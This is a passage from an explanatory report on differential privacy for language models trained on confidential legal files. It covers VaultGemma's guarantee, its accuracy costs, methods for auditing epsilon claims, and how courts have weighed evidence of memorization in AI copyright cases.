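Real attacks often fall well short of these limits. Hayes and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images of handwritten digits from the noisy sums at every training step, and began to succeed only at epsilons between 100 and 1,000. They got much closer to the theoretical limit when the attacker only had to pick the right image from a list of candidates. The Halden figure is more like an item on a list than an image, so a firm shouldn't count on a large safety margin. Hayes and colleagues also found that reconstruction success could differ significantly between two training runs with the same epsilon and delta but different batch sizes or noise levels.

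### What the guarantee counts as one unit

So far we have assumed that D and D′ differ by the whole secret. In practice they differ by one unit of privacy, which the developer chooses. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains this choice with a dataset of taxi trips. If the unit is a person, nobody can tell whether a particular person took any taxis. If the unit is a trip, nobody can tell whether a particular trip took place, but an attacker might learn roughly how many trips a person took.

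For language models the usual unit is a sequence, a fixed-length block of tokens. This is convenient because models train on such blocks, but a figure that recurs in drafts and emails falls into several of them. If the Halden figure appears in k sequences, removing it means changing k units, and the inequality applies k times over. Epsilon becomes k × ε. Starting from an epsilon of 2, the limits for the Halden figure are:

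| Sequences containing the figure | Total epsilon | Limit on recovering the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 12 | 16% |
| 7 or more | 14 or more | None |

Delta grows too, by a factor of about 3,400 for five sequences. The Gaussian version again gives a tighter limit. If the training procedure follows that curve, an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a μ of about 0.33, and μ also increases in proportion to the number of sequences. The limit would then be about 0.1 percent for five sequences and 7 percent for ten. Neither is low enough for a figure the firm has promised to keep secret.

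Brown and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that this problem affects all private text, because people tell each other secrets. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. A guarantee that covers everything Alice wrote does not cover Bob's message. They also found an email in the Enron archive in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. His wife had not written any of that email.

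A secret also doesn't become less sensitive because more people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before publishing anything. Differential privacy gives the weakest protection to secrets like this, which many people share. Brown and colleagues conclude that the only truly safe course is to train on text that its authors intended to be public.

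A law firm usually knows which client each file belongs to, so it can make the client the unit of privacy by clipping the combined gradient of all of a client's files. All the drafts and emails in the file of a client such as Halden then count together as one unit. References to Halden in another client's file would fall outside that unit, but the firm can search for them by name.

Client-level protection requires far more noise than document-level protection. Suppose a firm has a million documents and 10,000 clients, and each batch contains about 1,000 units, either documents or clients. Each document has a one in 1,000 chance of being in a given batch, while each client has a one in ten chance. By the rule of thumb for epsilon, the firm would need roughly 100 times as much noise to give clients the same guarantee over the same number of steps.

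### VaultGemma

The best-known language model with a guarantee covering all of its training text is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. With one billion weights, it was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 750 English words).

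The training data was 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences on average, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. Over 100,000 steps, it appeared in about four batches. Google used a noise multiplier of 0.61 and trained the model on 2,048 of its own AI chips.

Google explains in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that, under the guarantee, the model "essentially does not know" a private fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Google adds that a user-level guarantee would be better where data is clearly linked to users, as in a clinic or a law firm.

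An assessor could easily miss two details in the technical report on *VaultGemma*. Google built the training data by sampling documents from many collections, and it could pick the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most collections. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a document picked seven times, the total epsilon is 14, and the simple limit no longer applies to a secret like the Halden figure, even if the original collection contained the document only once. Google also split long documents into several sequences, so a figure that recurs throughout a long agreement would count more than once.

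Google's extraction tests detected no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi have since examined that result independently in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*.

The guarantee made the model considerably less capable. The table compares its benchmark scores, in percent, with those of a similar model trained without differential privacy and those of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

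| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes the result as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap was widest in general knowledge, as one might expect, because the method prevents a model from learning anything that appears only once in its training data.

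### What privacy costs in accuracy

A firm could accept a privately trained model that only knew less, but Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that such a model also makes more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on scientific topics and AI products that appeared after GPT-J's training data ended. They then asked the model to write articles on those topics. A program split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia entry. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct.

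| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Before this fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |

On AI topics, the model with an epsilon of 8 did no better than the model that had never seen the articles. The differences were small, and the one for an epsilon of 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. Human checkers found a larger gap. In the better half of the AI articles they examined, the source supported 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the claims by the model with an epsilon of 16.

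Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They found the same pattern in VaultGemma. On science topics, 39.5 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although its training predates all of those articles.

They also measured how often a model has to see a fact to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total.

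The experiment used a small model and a small dataset, where noise does the most damage, so a firm with millions of documents might do better. The results also show how cautious the formal limits can be. An epsilon of 13 guarantees nothing for a fact that appears 60 times per pass, yet the model hadn't learned it. A firm can't promise its clients this extra protection, because nobody has proved that it holds for other models or against better attacks.

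Tighter analysis recovers some of the lost accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues set the noise according to the actual risk of recovering a secret, instead of a conventional epsilon. They needed about 20 percent less noise for the same risk, and in one text classification task this raised accuracy from 52 to 70 percent.

### When only the fine-tuning was private

Most firms will fine-tune an existing model on their own files rather than train one from scratch. If they use DP-SGD, the guarantee covers only those files. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorized personal information from its pretraining data, and private fine-tuning does not erase it.

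Ramesh and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested the privately fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's original training data and found no significant loss of accuracy. If the noise preserves ordinary knowledge, it probably preserves memorized phone numbers too.

This may be enough for a firm that has promised to protect only its own clients, provided that the original model was never trained on their files. If the provider had already trained it on a chat that contained the Halden memo, the firm's epsilon would limit only what the model learned from the memo when the firm trained it again.

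The guarantee also doesn't cover steps outside the noisy training. VaultGemma splits text into tokens with the same tokenizer as earlier Gemma models, and Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy. Developers commonly try several training settings on the confidential data and keep the best one, without accounting for what this choice might reveal. These leaks are probably small, but a careful report should list them as outside the guarantee.

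### Protecting only the marked secrets

Most words in a law firm's files are not confidential, so protecting every word equally makes a model less accurate than it needs to be. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting only the secrets on a list. Its example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own software and doesn't want every employee to be able to extract each team's trading algorithms.

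The company lists its secrets and marks which training examples contain each one. For each secret, it states the chance that an attacker could guess the secret without the model, and the highest chance of recovery it will accept with the model. A program then gives each example a weight that sets how often it appears in batches, keeping as much data as possible while limiting the total appearances of each secret. The company then runs DP-SGD with just enough noise to meet every target.

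Ganesh and colleagues tested this on abstracts of scientific papers, with 100,000 fairly rare words standing in for secrets. Each word appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They assumed a blind guess would have a one in ten billion chance of being right, and allowed a recovery chance between 0.02 and 0.1 percent. Compared with DP-SGD on all the data, their method needed about one eighth of the noise, and the model's average prediction error on new text was about 7.5 percent lower. For these figures, they assumed a dataset and batches ten times as large as the ones they used, to imitate a bigger company.

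Differential privacy works well for long secrets, such as a page of code, because nobody could guess them. The privacy targets in the experiment let an attacker's chance of recovering a secret grow by a factor of at least two million, so they would not protect a settlement figure that the attacker already has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. A firm could set a stricter target for the figure, but that would require more noise and lose much of the benefit.

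The method also does not hide which secrets exist or which documents contain them. A trading company may not mind if employees know that a secret project exists, but a clinic can't accept this, and neither can a law firm whose clients want their involvement kept quiet. Ganesh and colleagues designed the method for companies that train on their own secrets and can decide how much risk to take. A law firm's files contain its clients' secrets, so the firm would need its clients' consent to protect some secrets less than others.

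Listing the secrets is perhaps the hardest step, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a software company could trace a secret by checking how its programs are linked and who edited them. A law firm would have to find every document that mentions the Halden figure, in whatever form. If it misses one, the calculated limit no longer holds for that figure.

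## Checking that a differential privacy claim is true

A differential privacy proof applies to a training procedure as written. A firm that buys a privately trained model, or trains one with someone else's software, relies on a program to follow that procedure correctly. If the program adds too little noise, the firm can quote an epsilon of 2 to its clients while the model protects them far less than that figure implies. Ordinary use won't expose the mistake, because a model trained with too little noise works better.

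A differential privacy claim can be wrong because the code departs from the algorithm, or because the accounting that produces epsilon assumes something the code doesn't do. Epsilon can also be correct but cover the wrong unit. For example, an epsilon calculated for single sequences doesn't apply to a settlement figure that appears in six of them.

Code that implements differential privacy often contains mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 violations across 12 open-source differential privacy libraries, including Opacus, a popular tool for DP-SGD. The paper's tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record and replays the first run's noisy results in the second. Any step that is supposed to ignore the data must then behave identically in both runs. The tool also compares how far one record shifts each quantity before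 noise is added with the shift the program assumed. An assessor who can see the code should start with this kind of check, because attacking finished models takes far more computation and doesn't show where the mistake is.

### Turning an attack into a number

A privacy audit uses the limit on membership inference in reverse. The limit says that the true-positive rate is at most e^ε × false-positive rate + δ. If an attack achieves certain rates, epsilon must be large enough to allow them:

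ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the simplest version, the auditor does the following:

1. Invent a canary, a record that should be easy to detect if the model trained on it.
2. Train many models, and toss a coin before each run to decide whether the canary goes in.
3. Attack each model and guess whether it trained on the canary.
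4. Compare the guesses with the coin tosses, and put the two rates into the formula.

Suppose the attack catches at least 4 percent of the models that trained on the canary and wrongly flags at most 1 percent of the others. With a negligible delta, epsilon is at least ln 4, or about 1.4, so a vendor who claimed an epsilon of 1 is wrong. A claim of 2 may be right, but the audit hasn't confirmed it, because a better attack might show that epsilon is above 2.

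An auditor can also use the models that the attack classifies as trained without the canary. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the second formula, ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR is the share of models trained without the canary that the attack classifies correctly, and FNR is the share of models trained with it that the attack misses. The auditor reports the larger of the two lower bounds on ε.

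An auditor can only estimate an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates, because they test a limited number of models. If an attack flagged one model correctly and none wrongly, using the observed rates directly would give an infinite epsilon. Auditors therefore use the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate that are statistically plausible. Suppose the attack flags 40 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. Those plausible limits are then about 2.87 and 1.83 percent, so the auditor can conclude only that epsilon is at least 0.45. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same observed rates, this lower bound would be about 1.3.

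Auditors usually work at 95 percent confidence, so they will wrongly reject a true claim about epsilon at most one time in 20. An auditor should use a stricter level before accusing a vendor of a false claim.

### Two ways a published epsilon was wrong

The best-known refutation is by Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They audited a new training method that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy at a claimed epsilon of 0.21. Their canary was a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without, and the attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. After allowing for chance, the rates were at least 4.491 percent and at most 0.274 percent:

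ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8

An audit showed that the privacy loss was more than ten times the claimed value, at a confidence of 99.99999999 percent. The program had accounted for the batch size twice, so its noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The method's developers accepted the finding. With the correct noise, the model was much less accurate.

Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99 percent confidence. They chose the canary and the attack's cutoff using separate models, which they then discarded, so that a lucky choice couldn't inflate the result. Failing to detect the canary would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible record and they tested only one.

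Accounting errors are harder to spot, because the code does what its developers intended. The usual epsilon calculation for DP-SGD assumes that each example enters each batch by an independent random draw. Sampling this way is slow with large datasets, so many developers shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, but still report the epsilon calculated for independent draws. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, trained a small image classifier on shuffled batches with a claimed epsilon of 1. They measured an epsilon of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which is consistent with the claim.

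The gap often appeared only with small batches and an attacker with unusual access to the training process. This makes it less worrying for many existing models, but a vendor who promises differential privacy has promised protection against such attackers. Google avoided this problem with VaultGemma by drawing batches at random and using accounting designed for that method.

### One training run instead of thousands

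Nobody will train 1,000 copies of a large language model for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do it with one. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a separate coin for each, so that about half go into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones went in and can skip the doubtful cases. If delta is negligible, the chance that any one guess is right is at most

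e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If a coin flip decides whether each record goes into the training data, differential privacy limits how often an attacker can guess the result correctly. The limit is 73 percent for an epsilon of 1 and 98.2 percent for an epsilon of 4, so a higher success rate over many guesses contradicts the claim. Steinke and colleagues used the weights from every training step to test an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 4, and found that its epsilon was at least 1.8.

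The number of guesses limits what such an audit can find. If an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets all of them right, the result shows only that epsilon is at least about 3, at 99 percent confidence. That audit could not contradict a claimed epsilon of 4, even if the developer had forgotten to add any noise. Contradicting that claim at 95 percent confidence takes at least 166 guesses, all correct. A firm that receives a clean audit report should therefore ask for the highest epsilon the audit could have shown.

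### Audits of language models

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, used the one-run method on language models fine-tuned with a proven epsilon of 4. They made 1,000 canaries, inserted half into the training data, and made 100 guesses about which had been inserted, using only the probabilities that the finished model gave to each token. Each canary was a string of random tokens followed by a secret token. They measured an epsilon of about 1 when the secret was a new token that appeared nowhere else in the training data. When it was an ordinary token picked at random, as in many developers' own tests, they measured an epsilon close to zero.

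*UniAud* (2025) reports similar gaps for earlier audits at the same proven epsilon. The table gives measured lower limits at 95 percent confidence.

| Audit | What the auditor could see | Proven epsilon | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, image classifier | Weights at every step | 4 | 1.8 |
| Earlier audits cited in *UniAud* | Weights at every step | 4 | About 2.2 |
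| Earlier audits cited in *UniAud* | Finished model only | 4 | About 1.3 |
| Panda and colleagues, GPT-2, new-token canaries | Finished model only | 4 | 0.74 to 1.24 |
| Panda and colleagues, GPT-2, random canaries | Finished model only | 4 | 0.05 to 0.13 |

The true epsilon lies somewhere between the measured and proven figures. The proven figure may be too high, because the proof assumes an attacker who watches every training step, or the measured figure may be too low, because the attacks are weak. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from each, so a firm can promise its clients only what the proven figure supports. For the Halden figure, an epsilon of 4 allows a recovery chance of 55 in a million, and the firm can't promise the 2.7 in a million that an epsilon of 1 would give.

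Panda and colleagues also detected no leakage when the model was trained on each canary only about once. VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times, in batches that each contained a tiny fraction of the data, so a similar audit would probably find little leakage whether or not the guarantee was sound.

The choice of canary can matter even more than the choice of attack. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails. Their canaries were emails invented by a language model with its randomness turned up, so that they resembled office correspondence but contained unlikely words. In one experiment they trained with so little noise that μ, the measure from Gaussian differential privacy, was in the hundreds even on a favourable assumption, which is no guarantee. Only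 the invented emails revealed serious leakage. When the canaries were random tokens, real emails, rare word pairs or made-up personal details, the model looked reasonably safe.

Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for treating a model as private. Because their canaries are invented, the auditor can also insert each one several times to measure how protection weakens for a secret that several of a law firm's documents share, such as the Halden figure.

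### Auditing a model after training

Only someone who controls the training run can randomly choose which examples go into it. Without that random choice, an attack may succeed for reasons unrelated to leakage. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B with differential privacy on several kinds of text. At a claimed epsilon of 8, their strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.78 on text resembling Pythia's original training data and 0.73 on unfamiliar text. They conclude that models with the same epsilon can leak different amounts in practice.

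The conclusion is plausible, but some of the figures are too high to measure leakage alone. A correct epsilon of 0.1 limits the AUC of any attack to about 0.525, but the average AUCs at that setting were above 0.6. Either the training was less private than claimed or the attack had another way to tell members from non-members. The second seems more likely, since the attack compared the model with another one trained on a different part of the same dataset.

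A model that leaks nothing can seem to leak if the members and non-members used to test it differ in other ways, as older and newer books do. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that estimates how easily an auditor could guess each text's membership from the text alone, and discounts the attack's success accordingly. On GPT-2, the corrected audit still gave a measurable lower limit on leakage, but the method needs members and non-members that are similar enough to compare.

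Some training data already contains random strings, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses, that can serve as canaries. Rossi and colleagues (2025) use them in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to use as non-members, without retraining the model. This is promising for regulators, who seldom control a training run, though they still need to know which strings were in the training data.

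### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google's technical report on *VaultGemma* gives a proven epsilon but no measured lower limit on it. Its extraction test detected no memorization in about a million randomly chosen training passages, which by the 3/n rule puts the rate for such passages at no more than about three in a million.

Diwan and colleagues chose their passages very differently. They took 15,000 from a public benchmark based on the Pile, a large open collection of text, of which 14,460 were usable. Each 100-token passage appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first half had only one possible continuation there. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens:

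| Model | Exact continuation, one attempt | Exact continuation, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | Not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 30 percent fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with twice as many weights and a similar training recipe. It once completed the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string nobody could guess. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "You can call Mark at", and two of the answers matched real people's details on the web. They don't treat these matches as evidence of memorization because they can't see the training data.

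These results don't contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. The passages were in the Pile at least five times and were probably more common on the wider web, and Google's sampling may have added further copies. For repeated sequences, the guarantee limits the chance of recovering an unguessable string to under 1 percent if the string was in ten training sequences, but sets no limit if it was in thirteen or more. The 7.6 percent would be a problem for the guarantee only if most of the completed passages were both unguessable and rare in the training data, which only Google could check. The test also had no matched controls, so some completions may be good guesses.

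A law firm should give the second test more weight than the first, because the firm's secrets tend to appear repeatedly across drafts and emails, as the passages Diwan and colleagues chose do in the Pile.

### What a buyer should ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published advice for organisations that have to judge such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy can't support that promise, because it limits how much the data adds to an attacker's chances but never reduces them to zero.

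*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges the factors to check as a pyramid. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, followed by the correctness of the algorithms and software, and then the security and collection of the data. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small epsilon gives little protection if the code is faulty or many employees can read the raw files. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. They replace a draft from December 2023 and come with sample code.

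Applied to a language model, this approach leads to questions that a buyer can put in writing:

- What is one unit, and how many units could contain the same client's secret?
- What are epsilon and delta, or the full privacy curve, and do they cover every training run on this data?
- Did the accounting assume the same way of choosing batches that the code used?
- Who audited the code and the finished model, with which canaries, and what was the highest epsilon the audit could have detected?
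- Which steps used the confidential data without noise, including the choice of training settings?
- Who can read the original files, the training logs and any intermediate versions of the model?

SP 800-226 is guidance, so a vendor can't present it as a certificate. If the vendor gives only epsilon and delta, the buyer has no means of checking them.

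## How courts have weighed evidence of memorization

Judges have so far examined memorization most closely in copyright cases. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, and in a growing number of them the owner of a text, song or picture alleges that a model reproduces it. To prove this, the owner needs a judge to accept a measurement of memorization, as does a firm that promises confidentiality and wants to prove that a model doesn't reproduce a document.

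### What an American court asks of an expert

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. Under the version in force since December 2023, the party calling an expert has to persuade the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
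- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might assess the reliability of an expert's method by asking whether it can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive, and judges may leave out those that don't suit the case.

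Proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal courts' rule-makers published it for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. It is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027, even if the remaining bodies approve it. The rule would probably cover a program's finding that a memo was "98 percent likely" to be in the training data. It would fit a screenshot of a chatbot reciting the memo less well, because the screenshot records an event and contains no inference.

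The methods differ most on error rates:

| Method | Known error rate? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction or probability score, calibrated against matched controls | Yes, for false alarms | Controls that the model never saw and that resemble the text |
| Comparison with a single control book | No | The choice of book |
| Extraction without controls | No | The reader's sense of what could be coincidence |
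| Membership inference on someone else's commercial model | No | Retraining the model without the text, which outsiders can't do |
| Random canary planted before training | Yes, for false alarms | A truly random choice that nobody repeats elsewhere |
| Test that finds no leak | Only for the prompts tried | Independent attempts, in numbers large enough to matter |
| Privacy audit | Yes, for wrongly rejecting a true epsilon | Random insertion of the canaries |
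| Differential privacy proof | A proven limit takes the place of an error rate | Code and accounting that match the proof |

Of the methods that work on an existing model without planted text, the calibrated comparison fits *Daubert* best, because the expert chooses the false-positive rate in advance. An opponent would attack the controls with good reason, because Cooper and colleagues say that researchers can only make a best effort to find matching true non-members. The method also dates from July 2026, so few experts have had time to review or adopt it.

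Lemley and Cooper warn that some published work labelled "extraction" doesn't rule out the possibility that the model produced the text by chance. An expert who cites such a study could face a well-founded objection.

All the error rates for existing models measure false alarms, so they matter more to an accused developer than to a firm that has to rule out missed leaks.

### Fifty words from Llama

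In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's comparison of three rulings, quotes the evidence on memorization. An expert used adversarial prompts, designed to draw out training text, but could not get any model to reproduce more than fifty words and punctuation marks. Meta had also trained its models further to stop them from reproducing certain text. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the authors' books in any meaningful way.

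Fifty words and punctuation marks is about the length of one suffix in the standard extraction test, so a researcher might well call an exact match of that length memorization. But the judge was deciding whether Llama's output could replace the books in the market, and for that purpose fifty words were trivial.

The finding is sound for these authors but not for Llama in general. In the study of 200 books, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. Lemley and Cooper report that prompts of various lengths taken from the book's opening sentences produced no near-copy. Given only the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the same code produced hundreds of pages of that novel nearly word for word. If Orwell's estate had been the plaintiff, the judge would have seen very different evidence about the same model.

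The ruling left open a separate claim about Meta's sharing of pirated copies. In another case about AI training, a federal appeals court later upheld a decision against the legal research company Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). That case gives little guidance on memorization. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized that the case was not about generative AI.

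### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes the tests in unusual detail.

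GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of named songs, then for the chorus and the verses. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o, and switched off web search in the assistants so the words could not have come from a web page. They instructed the assistants to act as experts who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics, and the lawyers submitted screenshots of them beside the originals. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

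The judges inferred memorization from that comparison alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) explains that German judges may evaluate evidence freely under section 286 of the code of civil procedure, so they did not need a full account of the technical process. They considered the songs too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug", but the judges reasoned that a model gives memorized words probabilities close to 100 percent and therefore reproduces them consistently. They held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the model, whatever the mechanism, and that this made the model itself a copy. In one instance, they found that fifteen words of a lyric were enough for infringement.

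The inference of memorization is convincing for whole verses. GEMA could have strengthened it with little extra effort by asking ChatGPT the same questions about songs released after the models' training. If ChatGPT had made up lyrics for those songs, the court would have had a baseline for guessing. A fifteen-word match is much shorter than researchers normally require, although this one came from a song the model had demonstrably trained on.

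The court also recorded as undisputed that researchers can tell from a model's probabilities whether an output is memorized, even without knowing the training data. That is too confident, because the error rate of such a test can't be measured on a commercial model. The point didn't affect the result, but it could in a case where the developer denies having trained on the text.

The newer GPT-5.1 refused to give the lyrics of one of the songs when the law firm asked. A company could show that refusal to a court as evidence about its current product, but it would not show that the lyrics had been removed from the weights, and the Munich court prohibited copies in the model separately from copies in the answers. The case is now at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes it as still under appeal.

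### One song in 176 attempts

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, before the same chamber, against the American music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, a report on the 143-page judgment, describes how GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, a style and a title, without specifying any melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated identical prompts until they had the recording they complained of:

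| Attempts needed for each of the six works |
|---|
| 176 (*Atemlos durch die Nacht*), 124 (*Big in Japan*), and 14, 12, 8 and 4 for the others |

If the attempts were independent and GEMA stopped at its first success, one success in 176 is consistent with a true success rate between about one in 7,000 and one in 50. The closest of 176 recordings will also match a song better than a single recording would, even if the model was never trained on that song. GEMA could have controlled for this by running 176 attempts on comparable unreleased songs.

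The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. They considered themselves listeners reasonably familiar with music and analyzed bass figures and intervals in the judgment. An American judge applying Rule 702 would probably have wanted testimony from a musicologist, whom Suno's lawyers would have asked for an error rate. Suno also objected that the outputs had required "complex, iteratively refined prompts", according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*, but the court found the prompts simple and open-ended.

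German law gives authors a right over making a work available to people at a time of their choosing. The court sided with Suno on this right, holding that a song that may take 176 prompts to appear isn't available in that sense. The 176 attempts did not help Suno on market harm, because the judges noted that the service had 2.21 million visitors in a single month, so a match on every 176th prompt would still have a significant effect. They added that not all models memorize their training data. The judgment isn't final.

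### A model with no proven copy

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs under British law. The judge rejected this, reasoning that an object can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy.

The judge in the Getty case relied partly on the model's size relative to its training data. Taylor Wessing reports that the training collection took up about 220 terabytes and the model's weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one. The weights are too small to hold every image but could still hold a particular one, just as a language model too small to hold its training data can still hold one memo. The judge accepted that memorization can happen, for example with watermarks that recur across many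 pictures. But Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model memorized any of its works, and she found no evidence that it had.

Taylor Wessing attributes the different outcomes in London and Munich mainly to the difference in evidence, which seems right. GEMA presented outputs that matched its songs, while Getty had no outputs that the judge could treat as evidence that the model stored a photograph. A company therefore can't cite *Getty* as a finding that models don't memorize.

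In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel and important point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. The appeal concerns how to interpret a statute, so it is unlikely to produce new evidence about what the model weights contain.

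The European Union's Court of Justice may settle part of the dispute for Germany. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, notes that the Munich judges saw no need to refer questions to that court and pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court in that case has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers. Such opinions don't bind the judges.

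### Whether a model that memorized a work contains a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model can generate long passages of a book word for word, it contains a copy of them, because its weights encode the passages and copyright law has long treated encoded works as copies. They call extraction "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause", so in their view a copy exists whether or not anybody prompts for it. The US Copyright Office likewise takes the position that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy.

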